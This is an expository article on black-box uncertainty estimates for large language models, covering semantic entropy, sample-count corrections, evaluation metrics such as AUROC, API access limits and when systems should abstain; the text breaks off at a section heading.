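# Black-box uncertainty estimates for large language models and their use in deciding when to abstain

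## Why disagreement among sampled answers can justify abstaining

Black-box uncertainty methods estimate how far to trust a large language model's (LLM's) answer using only the text the model returns. Many of these methods put the same question to the model several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. If they differ a lot, a system built on the model can abstain by withholding the answer or passing the question to a person or another system. Researchers developed these methods because LLMs produce false statements as fluently as true ones, and many commercial models don't let outsiders see the computation behind an answer.

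Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes an LLM that was asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?" several times with identical instructions. It sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutant. A reader who saw only the G12D answer would have no warning that it was wrong. But if they saw ten answers, six naming G12C and four naming G12D, they would know that at least four were wrong, even without knowing any pharmacology, because the two answers can't both be right.

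Agreement gives no such guarantee. Ten answers that all name G12D would look perfectly steady and would all be false.

### How a model draws an answer

An LLM writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a numerical score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*). The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If it always picks the most probable token, the same question tends to produce the same answer. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the answer may change from one run to the next. An answer drawn at random in this way is called a sample, and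 N is the number of samples a method draws for one question.

A setting called the temperature controls how much randomness enters the draw. If the network gives token *i* the score *z*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12" and there are only two possible continuations, "C" with a score of 2 and "D" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "C" 73% of the time and "D" 27% of the time. At a temperature of 2, the split narrows to 62% and 38%. At 0.1, the model writes "D" about once in 22,000 draws, so the sampled text shows almost none of the uncertainty in the scores.

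The same figures show why the number of samples matters. At a temperature of 1, three samples will all agree about 41% of the time, making the question look safe to answer, while ten samples will all agree only about 4% of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 1 for their main question-answering tests. They excluded unlikely tokens by keeping only the 50 most probable at each step (top-K sampling) and cutting off the tail once the kept tokens covered 90% of the probability (nucleus, or top-p, sampling). Separately, they drew one answer at a temperature of 0.1, treated it as the model's best answer, and checked its accuracy. The varied samples therefore serve only to measure uncertainty about a question, and a user would receive the low-temperature answer.

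### Confabulations and other hallucinations

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement by a model. For example, Shorinwa and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for the best cookbook by Jamie Feldman, who is probably fictional. The model returned *The Ultimate Guide to Cooking for One*, but an internet search found no such book. When they asked how confident it was, the reply began with an apology and gave a different title, *The Jewish Cookbook*, which exists but is by Leah Koenig.

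The word "hallucination" covers failures with quite different causes, and Farquhar and colleagues think it unhelpful to lump them together. They reserve the term "confabulation" for a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on an irrelevant detail such as the random seed, the number that starts off the random draws. The wrong answer G12D is a confabulation because another seed gives G12C.

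Other false answers do not depend on the seed. A model that learned from text full of a common misconception will tend to repeat it. Training may have rewarded a certain falsehood, or the model may fail at a type of reasoning in the same way each time. All of these can produce consistent errors, which are false answers that the model repeats in nearly every sample. In a single sample, a consistent error looks just like a confabulation, and only sampling again can distinguish the two. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only confabulations, and say their method does not guarantee factual answers.

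### Uncertainty, confidence and calibration

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) makes a distinction between uncertainty and confidence that is useful for abstention. An uncertainty score, *U(x)*, belongs to a question *x* and describes how widely the possible answers spread. A confidence score, *C(x, y)*, belongs to one answer *y* to that question. With six samples for G12C and four for G12D, the sotorasib question has a single uncertainty score, whichever answer the system shows. A simple measure of confidence would be the share of samples that agree with each answer, 0.6 for G12C and 0.4 for G12D. Shorinwa and colleagues note that much of the field instead treats uncertainty as simply a lack of confidence, as they do themselves.

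Neither number need be a probability of being right. Whether it can serve as one is a matter of calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, write the ideal as

$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid C(x,y)=q) = q$$

so that, of all the answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% are correct. They separate this from ranking, the ability to put correct answers ahead of incorrect ones. Lin and colleagues argue that ranking has to come first. If a score cannot tell good answers from bad ones, there is little point in asking whether it runs too high, whereas a score that ranks well can go through calibration afterwards.

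### Measuring a score against right and wrong answers

The table uses an invented example of ten questions to show how researchers evaluate abstention based on disagreement. For each question, a system samples ten answers and groups them by meaning. The uncertainty score is the share of answers outside the largest group, so it is 0 when all ten agree and 0.9 when no two do. The rows run from the lowest score to the highest. In each row, the last three columns describe a system that answers every question down to that row and abstains on the rest.

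| Uncertainty score | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Rejection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | right | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | right | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | wrong | 30% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.3 | right | 40% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.4 | right | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5 | right | 60% | 17% | 83% |
| 0.6 | wrong | 70% | 29% | 71% |
| 0.7 | right | 80% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.8 | wrong | 90% | 33% | 67% |
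| 0.9 | wrong | 100% | 40% | 60% |

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those questions, and rejection accuracy is the share of them that it gets right, so the two add up to 100%. If the system answers everything, it is wrong 40% of the time. If it abstains whenever the score exceeds 0.5, it answers six questions and gets one wrong, a selective risk of 17%. It also withholds one right answer, which has a score of 0.7.

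Selective risk can rise as the system abstains more often. At 30% coverage it is 33%, twice as high as at 60%, because the wrong answer with a score of 0.2 makes up a larger share of the answers given. Eight of ten samples agreed on that wrong answer, and any threshold that excludes it also excludes most of the correct answers.

The most common summary of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. The four wrong answers and six right ones here make 24 pairs, and the wrong answer has the higher score in 19 of them. The AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

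Farquhar and colleagues also report the area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC), which summarizes accuracy across all possible cut-offs. In the example, it is 0.78, calculated as the plain average of the last column. The AURAC depends more than the AUROC on the model's accuracy before any abstention. If the score had ranked all six right answers first, the AUROC would have been 1 but the AURAC only 0.89, because four of the ten answers would still be wrong.

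A good AUROC does not show that a score is calibrated, meaning that it can be read as a probability. Subtracting each uncertainty score from 1 gives a confidence. The first five questions have an average confidence of 0.8, which exactly matches their accuracy, since four of the five answers are right. The last five have an average confidence of 0.3, and two of the five answers are right. Halving every uncertainty score keeps the questions in the same order, so the AUROC does not change, but the average confidences rise to 0.9 and 0.65, well above the accuracies of 0.8 and 0.4.

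### The argument in five premises

The case for abstention often appears in a single sentence. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SeSE*, write that reliable uncertainty estimates let models abstain when uncertain and thereby avoid hallucinations. Spelled out for methods that compare samples, the argument has five premises:

1. Many of a model's errors vary from one sample to the next.
2. The text of the samples is enough to measure that variation.
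3. The resulting score ranks wrong answers above right ones.
4. An operator can set a threshold on the score at an acceptable error rate.
5. Withholding or flagging the answers above the threshold reduces harm.

The method can detect errors only if they vary between samples, so confabulations must make up a good part of the model's mistakes on its users' questions. If all its mistakes were consistent errors, the method would detect none of them. Sampling must also be random enough for the answers to vary, and each sample must come from a fresh request. If earlier answers are in the model's context, it may repeat them, and if the system caches a reply and returns it each time, the samples will agree perfectly.

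Measuring the variation requires a way to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. "The target of sotorasib is KRAS G12C" and "The target of sotorasib is KRAS G12D" share six of their eight distinct words but contradict each other. "It inhibits the G12C mutant of KRAS" agrees with the first sentence but shares only four of ten distinct words with it. Counting shared words would therefore rate the contradictory pair as more similar than the pair that agrees. The usual remedy is to test for entailment, meaning whether one statement, if true, makes another true. A second model runs the test, either a general LLM or a smaller natural language inference (NLI) model built for the purpose. Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues propose, relies on such tests. The measured variation is reliable only to the extent that the second model's results are accurate.

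A score can measure disagreement accurately and still rank answers badly, because sampled answers can differ for reasons other than ignorance. Lin and colleagues mention the question of when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl, as it stood in 2023. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so a model that answers 2017 half the time and 2018 the other half has made no mistake. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric. It comes from the question or the world, so further training can't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that better knowledge would remove. Most methods measure the two together, and the total ranks answers well only if each question has one right answer or the questions are all about equally open-ended.

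Setting a threshold requires questions with known answers that resemble the questions the system will receive in use. In the ten-question example, a threshold of 0.5 gave a selective risk of 17%, but ten questions are far too few to show that this figure would hold for the next thousand. There must also be a threshold at which both the error rate and the coverage are tolerable. In the example, an operator who could accept an error rate of 5% would have had to settle for coverage of 20% or less.

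Harm depends on what happens after the system abstains. According to Wang and Zhang, it can decline to answer, check the answer against an outside source, route the question to a stronger model or defer to a human expert. Each option has drawbacks and helps only if something better than the model's own answer is available in time. Flagging helps only if people read the flag and act on it. The example system also withheld one right answer, and in a hospital or a court a missing right answer can itself do harm.

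Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises. Measuring AUROC tests the ranking directly and the two premises before it indirectly. It does not show that a threshold will hold in a new setting, or anything about harm, which depends on people and procedures outside the model.

### What outsiders can see of a model

A black-box method uses only the text that a model returns, while a white-box method uses the model's token probabilities or internal states. Lin and colleagues point out that a black-box method may still use the internal numbers of the NLI model that compares the answers, since that is a separate, much smaller model that the user runs.

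Users have different levels of access to a model. Some interfaces return the probability of each token the model wrote, and perhaps of a few likely alternatives. A user can then multiply the token probabilities to get the probability of the exact wording, or ask the model whether its answer is true and read off the probability of "True". Access to the model's internals allows other methods. For comparison with their own method, Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from an LLM's final hidden state (the list of numbers from which it computes the next token) whether its answer would be right. This requires the model's files, and Lin and colleagues add that many models are too large for most users to run even when the files are public.

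Providers change whether they expose token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues ran their GPT-4 experiments without them because OpenAI did not offer them at the time, but noted on publication that it now did. Access then became more restricted with reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps, usually hidden from the user, before the answer. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported that GPT-5-series models rejected requests for token probabilities with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", although GPT-5.1 still returned some.

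As of late 2026, OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* lists temperature, top_p and token probabilities as unsupported whenever reasoning is on. Users cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they can neither set the temperature nor see token probabilities for those models. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept a reasoning effort of "none", which lifts the restriction. But a user who turns reasoning off to get token probabilities is measuring a different process from the one that produces the model's best answers.

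Anthropic's recent models are at least as closed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that reasoning is always on for both models and instructs developers to omit temperature, top_p and top_k. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS's model page, *Claude Fable 5*, permits only a temperature of 1.0 or none at all, and a top_p of at least 0.99. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a page on using Claude through OpenAI's programming tools, states that Claude 4.7 and newer models return an error for any temperature below 1. Requests made through those tools can return only one answer each, and any request for token probabilities is ignored. Older models are less restricted. Anthropic's *Release notes* of November 2026 still refer to requests that set a non-default temperature on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

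Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* mentions an adjustable temperature, settings that return more information about the tokens in a response, and a seed. With a fixed seed, the model repeats its response only on a best-effort basis, so its answers can still vary. This variation is no substitute for proper sampling, and a user who wants varied answers should leave the seed unset.

Users can still sample varied answers from Claude even though its temperature is fixed at 1. Repeated requests produce fresh random draws, and Farquhar and colleagues chose the same temperature for their own samples. However, users cannot generate a separate low-temperature answer, so they must show one of the ordinary samples instead, perhaps one from the largest group. They also cannot raise the temperature to get more variation if ten samples look suspiciously alike.

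Cost is the other constraint. If an interface returns only one answer per request, ten samples require ten requests, each with its own reasoning tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens. If an answer takes 1,000 tokens, including reasoning, one sample costs 4 cents in output charges and ten cost 40 cents. Comparing the answers' meanings costs extra.

### One score for many models

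A text-only score needs only a model's answers, so a user can compute it the same way for a model on a laptop, GPT-6 Astra and its successors. Wang and Zhang observe that this kind of method is the only feasible one for many commercial models. It also lets a hospital or a law firm check a model without the provider's cooperation.

The same score can still mean different things for different models. Some models vary their answers more than others at the same temperature, and models also differ in accuracy and in the share of their errors that are confabulations. Even a routine upgrade can change the sampling process. Claude Opus 5.5 reasons at medium effort by default and Claude Fable 5.2 at high, so switching between these models also changes the effort level unless the program sets it explicitly. Anthropic advises developers who make the switch to rerun their own evaluations at the different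 effort levels.

Suppose a second model gets the same six of the ten questions right and ranks all ten in the same order, but its answers vary half as much, so every score halves. The AUROC is still 0.79, but the highest score is now 0.45, so a system that kept the old cut-off of 0.5 would answer all ten questions and get 40% wrong. An operator would notice the jump in coverage at once, but would need a new set of questions with known answers to tell whether the model was more accurate or only less varied.

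## Semantic entropy over clusters of meaning

The share of answers outside the largest group is a crude measure of disagreement because it ignores how those answers differ from one another. If six of ten answers name G12C, the share is 0.4 whether the other four all name G12D or name four different proteins. Entropy, a measure from information theory, is higher in the second case. It is zero when one outcome is certain and rises as probability spreads more evenly over more outcomes. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) were the first to compute entropy over the meanings of a model's answers, which they called semantic entropy. A year later, Farquhar and colleagues added a version that needs only text.

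### Why entropy over wordings misleads

If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, their entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Kuhn and colleagues use the example of a model asked for the capital of France to show how entropy over wordings can overstate uncertainty. If the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, although the model now gives the right city nine times in ten. Adding the two Paris probabilities before applying the formula lowers the entropy to 0.33.

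Longer answers make the problem worse, because a sentence has many more paraphrases than a single word. They also have lower probabilities, since each extra token multiplies the probability by a factor below 1. They therefore add more to the entropy whether or not the model is more uncertain. The usual remedy is to average the log-probability over the tokens instead of summing it. Farquhar and colleagues do this but concede that it has little theoretical justification.

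### From ten samples to one number

Semantic entropy takes five steps:

1. Draw *N* answers to the same question.
2. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
3. Compare each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster. If each of the two entails the other, add the new answer to that cluster. If it matches none, start a new one.
4. Estimate the probability of each cluster.
5. Compute the entropy of those probabilities.

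Entailment has to hold in both directions because entailment in one direction shows only that one answer is more specific than the other. "It targets KRAS G12C" entails "It targets KRAS", but not the reverse. The classifier also needs the question as input, because "Paris" on its own states nothing and so cannot entail "The capital of France is Paris".

To compare answers, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, an NLI model with 1.5 billion parameters that labels each pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They checked the clustering by hand on 300 generated answers and found it correct for 92.7% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues preferred to use GPT-3.5 to judge entailment, and its judgements agreed well with those of human raters. Ten answers form 45 pairs,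 but if all ten mean the same, comparing each new answer only with the first member of each cluster takes just nine comparisons. Each comparison tests entailment in both directions.

Writing *c* for a cluster and *s* for an answer in it, the quantity to estimate is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

The standard version is a white-box method. It adds up the token-based probabilities of the sampled answers in each cluster and rescales the totals to sum to 1. The 2023 paper prints a different estimator, an unweighted average of −ln *P* over the clusters found, which would give 1.20 for the Paris example instead of 0.33. The 2024 version weights each cluster by its probability, as the definition requires.

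Discrete semantic entropy needs no token probabilities. It estimates the probability of a cluster as the share of samples that fall into it:

$$P(c \mid x) \approx \frac{n_c}{N}$$

where *n*_c is the number of samples in cluster *c*. If ten samples fall into clusters of 6, 3 and 1, the score is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.898 nats. The table compares this with other ways that ten samples can divide.

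| Cluster sizes | Share outside the largest cluster | Discrete semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| 6, 4 | 0.4 | 0.673 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.4 | 0.898 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1.228 |
| ten clusters of 1 | 0.9 | 2.303 |

The last value, ln 10, is the maximum for ten samples. The maximum for five samples is ln 5, or 1.609, so a threshold chosen for one sample size does not carry over to another. Many questions will also have tied scores, because ten samples allow only 42 combinations of cluster sizes.

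Leaving out token probabilities seems to make little difference. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared cluster probabilities computed with and without them for five open models on four sets of questions, and found the two nearly identical on average. Token probabilities helped in a few cases where a very rare meaning appeared early, because the white-box version gave that meaning less weight.

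### The test on 30 combinations of model and task

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models from 2023: three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct. Five question sets covered trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, real Google searches and elementary mathematics. For each of the 30 combinations of model and question set, they used 400 test questions, asked for one-sentence answers and drew ten samples per question. GPT-4 judged whether a separate low-temperature answer to each question matched the reference answer.

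Semantic entropy was compared with three other white-box methods. Naive entropy measures entropy over the wordings of answers rather than their meanings. P(True) shows the model its own sampled answers, asks whether the most probable one is true, and takes the probability of the token for "true". Its prompt also contains up to 20 solved examples. Embedding regression is a classifier trained on the model's final hidden state.

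| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

The discrete version performed similarly to the standard one. Averages for the different model families and sizes all lay between 0.78 and 0.81, so the result is unlikely to be due to one favourable model.

Semantic entropy did better than naive entropy because it did not flag questions whose answers differed only in wording. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B variously linked it to the cell's actin skeleton, recombination during meiosis and the breakdown of lipids. Both kinds of entropy flagged that question. When asked which construction sector covers refineries and power plants, the model gave the same answer in several phrasings. Naive entropy wrongly flagged this question, but semantic entropy did not.

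Some features of the design limit how widely the figures apply. Several of the datasets come with passages that contain the answers, and the researchers left these out because the models were right too often with them for a study of confabulation. The mix of errors may therefore be different in a system that supplies documents to the model. The test also counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors that the method cannot detect, so the researchers regard 0.790 as a lower bound on its ability to find confabulations. P(True) improved with model size, so the researchers suggest that it might become more competitive for very capable models.

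### When two answers count as the same

In one published failure, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It answered 1 October 1998, and the reference answer was 1998. Some of its samples gave the full date and others only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the algorithm put them in different clusters and flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation. With two full dates and one bare year, the entropy is 0.64 nats, and the maximum for three samples is 1.10. Naive entropy did not flag the answer, because the wordings barely differed.

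Farquhar and colleagues comment that the exact day was probably irrelevant here, but it could be decisive for a lawyer calculating whether a claim is out of time. Two-way entailment applies one standard of precision to every use, and an operator may need a different one.

Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule when they checked individual claims in biographies, treating two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule would merge the BSkyB answers, but it can also merge answers that contradict each other. For example, "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" both entail "a mutant form of KRAS". If the vague answer comes first, both specific answers join its cluster and the entropy is zero. If a specific answer comes first, the other specific answer contradicts it and stays out of its cluster.

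In theory, the strict rule avoids this, since two answers that both mean the same as a third must mean the same as each other. But NLI models make mistakes, and can judge two answers equivalent to a third but not to each other. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) counted the pairs that shared a cluster without passing the two-way test, and found roughly one per hundred trivia questions, with five short answers per question.

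Splitting answers that belong together is the more common mistake. McCabe and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer each of 131 questions 100 times. The questions allowed several correct answers, such as a request to name a piece by Beethoven. A person then sorted the answers by meaning. On questions where that person found only one meaning, an NLI model still separated about 11% of the pairs, and GPT-4o-mini separated about 20%. Each false split raises the entropy of a question that the model answered consistently. Using ten samples, however, biases the score downward.

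### Meanings that ten samples miss

A meaning with a probability of 0.05 has about a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples, since 0.95¹⁰ is 0.60. It would take 59 samples to bring that chance below 5%. The discrete estimate assigns no probability to meanings absent from the samples, so on average it underestimates the semantic entropy.

If a model's answers to a question have two possible meanings, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the true entropy is 0.199 nats. The estimate from ten samples is zero 60% of the time, 0.325 when the rare meaning appears once, and higher when it appears twice. The average estimate is 0.147, about a quarter too low. The underestimate is larger for questions whose answers have many rare meanings. Ten samples can't give an estimate above 2.303 nats, even when the true entropy is higher.

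McCabe and colleagues measured the shortfall on real models by comparing the discrete score from ten samples with white-box semantic entropy from 100 samples. This reference is itself an estimate, although further samples were adding little by that point. The discrete score was lower than the reference on average. Its largest errors were on the biomedical questions of BioASQ, which can have up to 15 reference answers. The mean squared error there was between 1.64 and 2.04, equivalent to a typical error of about 1.3 or 1.4 nats.

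The operator can't correct for low scores just by lowering the threshold, because the bias varies between questions. There is no bias when all the possible answers to a question share one meaning, but the score is much too low when the answers have a long tail of rare meanings, and two such questions can end up with the same score.

### Correcting for what the sample lacks

Ecologists face the same difficulty when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. McCabe and colleagues borrow their solution. With clusters of 6, 3 and 1, it works as follows:

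1. Count the meanings that appear exactly once, *f*₁. Here there is one. Many such singletons suggest that other meanings remain unseen.
2. Estimate coverage with the Good–Turing formula, 1 − *f*₁/*N*, which gives 0.9.
3. Divide the number of meanings observed, *k*, by the coverage. The estimated total is 3/0.9, or 3.33.
4. Compute a second total from graded similarities between the answers, a method due to Lin and colleagues, and keep the larger of the two. If all *N* answers differ, step 3 would divide by zero, so use only the second total.
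5. Multiply each cluster's share by the ratio of observed to estimated meanings. If 3.33 is the larger total, the shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, which leaves 0.1 for meanings not yet seen.
6. Compute an entropy in which rare meanings count for more.

With *p̃* for the reduced shares, the last step is

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\tilde{p}_i \ln \tilde{p}_i}{1-(1-\tilde{p}_i)^N}$$

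The denominator is the chance that a meaning of that probability appears at least once in *N* samples. For the smallest cluster it is 0.61, so that cluster's contribution grows from 0.217 to 0.355. The increase makes up for similarly rare meanings that the sample missed. The corrected entropy is 1.06 nats, up from 0.898.

Step 3 is approximate. The Good–Turing formula estimates the total probability of the observed meanings, but the division uses this estimate as the fraction of all meanings that were observed. The two are equal only if every meaning is equally likely. Unseen meanings are usually rarer, so the estimated number of meanings will still tend to be too low.

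The correction also does little when all ten samples agree, which may be when it matters most. There are then no singletons, so the estimated coverage is 100%. The model with a 5% chance of giving a second answer therefore still scores zero, or close to it, in 60% of cases.

Still, the corrected score came closer to the 100-sample reference in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The mean squared error fell from 2.04 to 0.73 for Mistral on BioASQ, and from 0.68 to 0.45 for Llama 3.1 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. In three cases with Gemma 3, a very rare meaning appeared within the first ten samples, and the correction overshot badly.

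To test whether a more accurate entropy estimate detects more wrong answers, McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven methods by how often each had the higher AUROC in pairwise comparisons. The corrected entropy ranked fourth or fifth, while the plain discrete and white-box versions ranked between seventh and eleventh. Using the estimated number of meanings from step 4 as the score did at least as well as the corrected entropy, ranking between first and fourth.

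A bigger problem for the original argument is that entropy over wordings ranked third or fourth, ahead of semantic entropy. In the 2024 test, it had trailed semantic entropy by a tenth of a point of AUROC. The two studies used different models and questions, and neither isolates the cause of the reversal. Such a ranking also shows which method wins more often, but not by how much.

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, focus on even smaller samples. Their score, SHADE, also combines a count based on coverage with one based on a similarity graph, but it combines them differently depending on the estimated coverage *C*. When *C* is above a set threshold, the formula simplifies to the number of meanings observed plus (1 − *C*) times the graph count. Below the threshold, a smooth maximum gives more weight to the larger count. SHADE then makes a small adjustment for sample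 size and computes an entropy of the same form as the one above.

SHADE's estimate of coverage uses meanings seen twice, *f*₂, as well as singletons:

$$C = 1 - a f_1 - b f_2, \qquad a = \frac{1 - 2.08\,N^{-0.7}}{N}, \qquad b = 4.1\,N^{-1.7}$$

With five samples, these constants give a meaning seen twice a weight of 0.27 and a meaning seen once a weight of 0.07. This is odd, because a repeated meaning is normally evidence that the sample has missed less. The text also describes the adjustment for sample size as a subtraction, but the formula adds it.

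With five samples, SHADE had a mean AUROC of 0.694 over four sets of questions, compared with 0.671 for plain entropy. With ten, SHADE stayed at 0.694 while plain entropy rose to 0.705, even though SHADE still estimated the number of meanings more accurately. The results table lists discrete semantic entropy separately, at 0.649 with ten samples, although the paper defines it as the same calculation as plain entropy. This gap of 0.056 between two versions of one measure makes the smaller differences between SHADE and plain entropy hard to trust.

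Both corrections infer the unseen meanings from the pattern of the seen ones. A user with token probabilities can instead measure the missing probability directly, by adding up the probabilities of the distinct answers sampled and subtracting the total from 1. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (2025) proposed using this missing probability as a score on its own, while acknowledging that it ignores uncertainty among the observed answers. Evidential semantic entropy combines both kinds of uncertainty.

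Semantic entropy can overlook the probability of answers that were not sampled. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whose coronation William Walton's march "Crown Imperial" was written for. The five sampled answers are George VI (in two spellings), Queen Elizabeth II, "Queen Elizabeth" and Edward VIII. Their combined probability is 0.8 in one scenario and 0.4 in another, but their relative probabilities are the same. Ordinary semantic entropy rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, so it is 1.07 nats in both scenarios.

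The evidential version keeps the missing probability, which is 0.2 in the first scenario and 0.6 in the second. It first lists five possibilities: George VI, Elizabeth II, some other Queen Elizabeth, Edward VIII and anyone else. It then splits each cluster's probability equally among the possibilities that cluster covers, so "Queen Elizabeth" gives half its share to Elizabeth II and half to some other Queen Elizabeth. It splits the missing probability equally among all five. In the second scenario, George VI gets 0.25 from the samples and 0.12 from the missing 0.6, a total of 0.37. The entropy of the resulting distribution is 1.27 nats in the first scenario and 1.52 in the second.

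Across 40 combinations of model and dataset, with five short answers per question, this method beat each of the seven methods it was compared with significantly more often than not. The margins were mostly small. On TriviaQA, for example, it raised the AUROC of Llama 2 7B from 0.817 to 0.832. It can also indicate uncertainty when all the samples agree, because the model may have given the repeated answer only a moderate probability. But the researchers note that it needs token probabilities as well as text, so it can't be used with models that don't expose them. It also doesn't suit long answers, because any particular long sentence is so improbable that nearly all the probability would count as missing.

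### Entropy over exact answers

Clustering by meaning is worth the extra computation only if the same answer comes in many wordings. In experiments by Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues, semantic entropy often had only a slight advantage over naive entropy on short answers. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the two scored within about 0.01 of each other on all four datasets. For the 7B base model, naive entropy scored slightly higher on two datasets, but on SQuAD, a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia, it scored 0.673 and semantic entropy scored 0.776.

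Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, do without the entailment model. They draw five samples at a temperature of 0.7, extract the final answer from each and compute the entropy over the exact answers. A simple program extracts the last number in a mathematics problem or the chosen letter in a multiple-choice question, and treats 26 and 26.00 as the same. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 130 prompts each.

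Their measure did about as well as their version of semantic entropy. Both had an AUROC of 0.799 for Sonnet and 0.750 for Haiku, and the simpler measure was slightly ahead for GPT-4o-mini (0.793 to 0.766) and GPT-4o (0.643 to 0.609). A near tie was to be expected, because that version of semantic entropy also grouped answers by exact match, and the researchers acknowledge that it is functionally equivalent to their own measure for such tasks. The experiment shows that entropy over extracted answers can predict errors without an NLI model, but it does not test whether clustering by meaning would improve the predictions.

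The score was most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.963, on prompts that imposed a rule, such as writing a sentence without digits. For these prompts, the "answer" that the program extracted was whether the output obeyed the rule, and therefore whether it was correct. An operator who has such a check can apply it directly to the output and does not need an uncertainty score. No such check exists for multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems, where the AUROC was 0.656 and 0.680 respectively.

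Most of the useful information lay in whether the samples disagreed at all. Across all models and tasks, the five answers agreed in 421 cases, of which 40 were wrong (9.5%). They disagreed in 99 cases, of which 61 were wrong (61.6%). A score based only on whether the answers disagreed, not on how much, would have an AUROC of about 0.76 on these pooled results. Flagging every disagreement would miss 40 of the 101 errors, because in those cases the model gave the same wrong answer five times.

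Exact matching requires answers in a standard form, which a user can often get by asking for a number, a name or one of several options. On free text, it would wrongly count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement, as entropy over wordings does. Arana and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose grouping paraphrases in future work on open-ended answers.

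## Graph measures of graded similarity between answers

Exact matching and clustering by meaning both treat two answers as either the same or different, but many answers partly overlap. Zhao and colleagues print ten answers that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave when asked which organs lupus mostly affects. All ten name the skin and the kidneys, and eight name the joints. Some add the heart, brain, lungs, lymph nodes or immune system. A strict two-way entailment test would sort them into seven clusters (one of three answers, one of two and five of one), because most lists differ by an item or two. The discrete semantic entropy is then 1.83 nats, not far below the maximum of 2.30 for ten answers. A system that abstained at this level would withhold the model's low-temperature answer (skin, kidneys and heart), which the researchers' automatic grader marked correct.

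Graph measures replace the yes-or-no test with a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of answers. Each answer is a node, and the weight of the link between two nodes is their similarity. The measures differ in how they turn these weights into one number.

### Choosing the similarity

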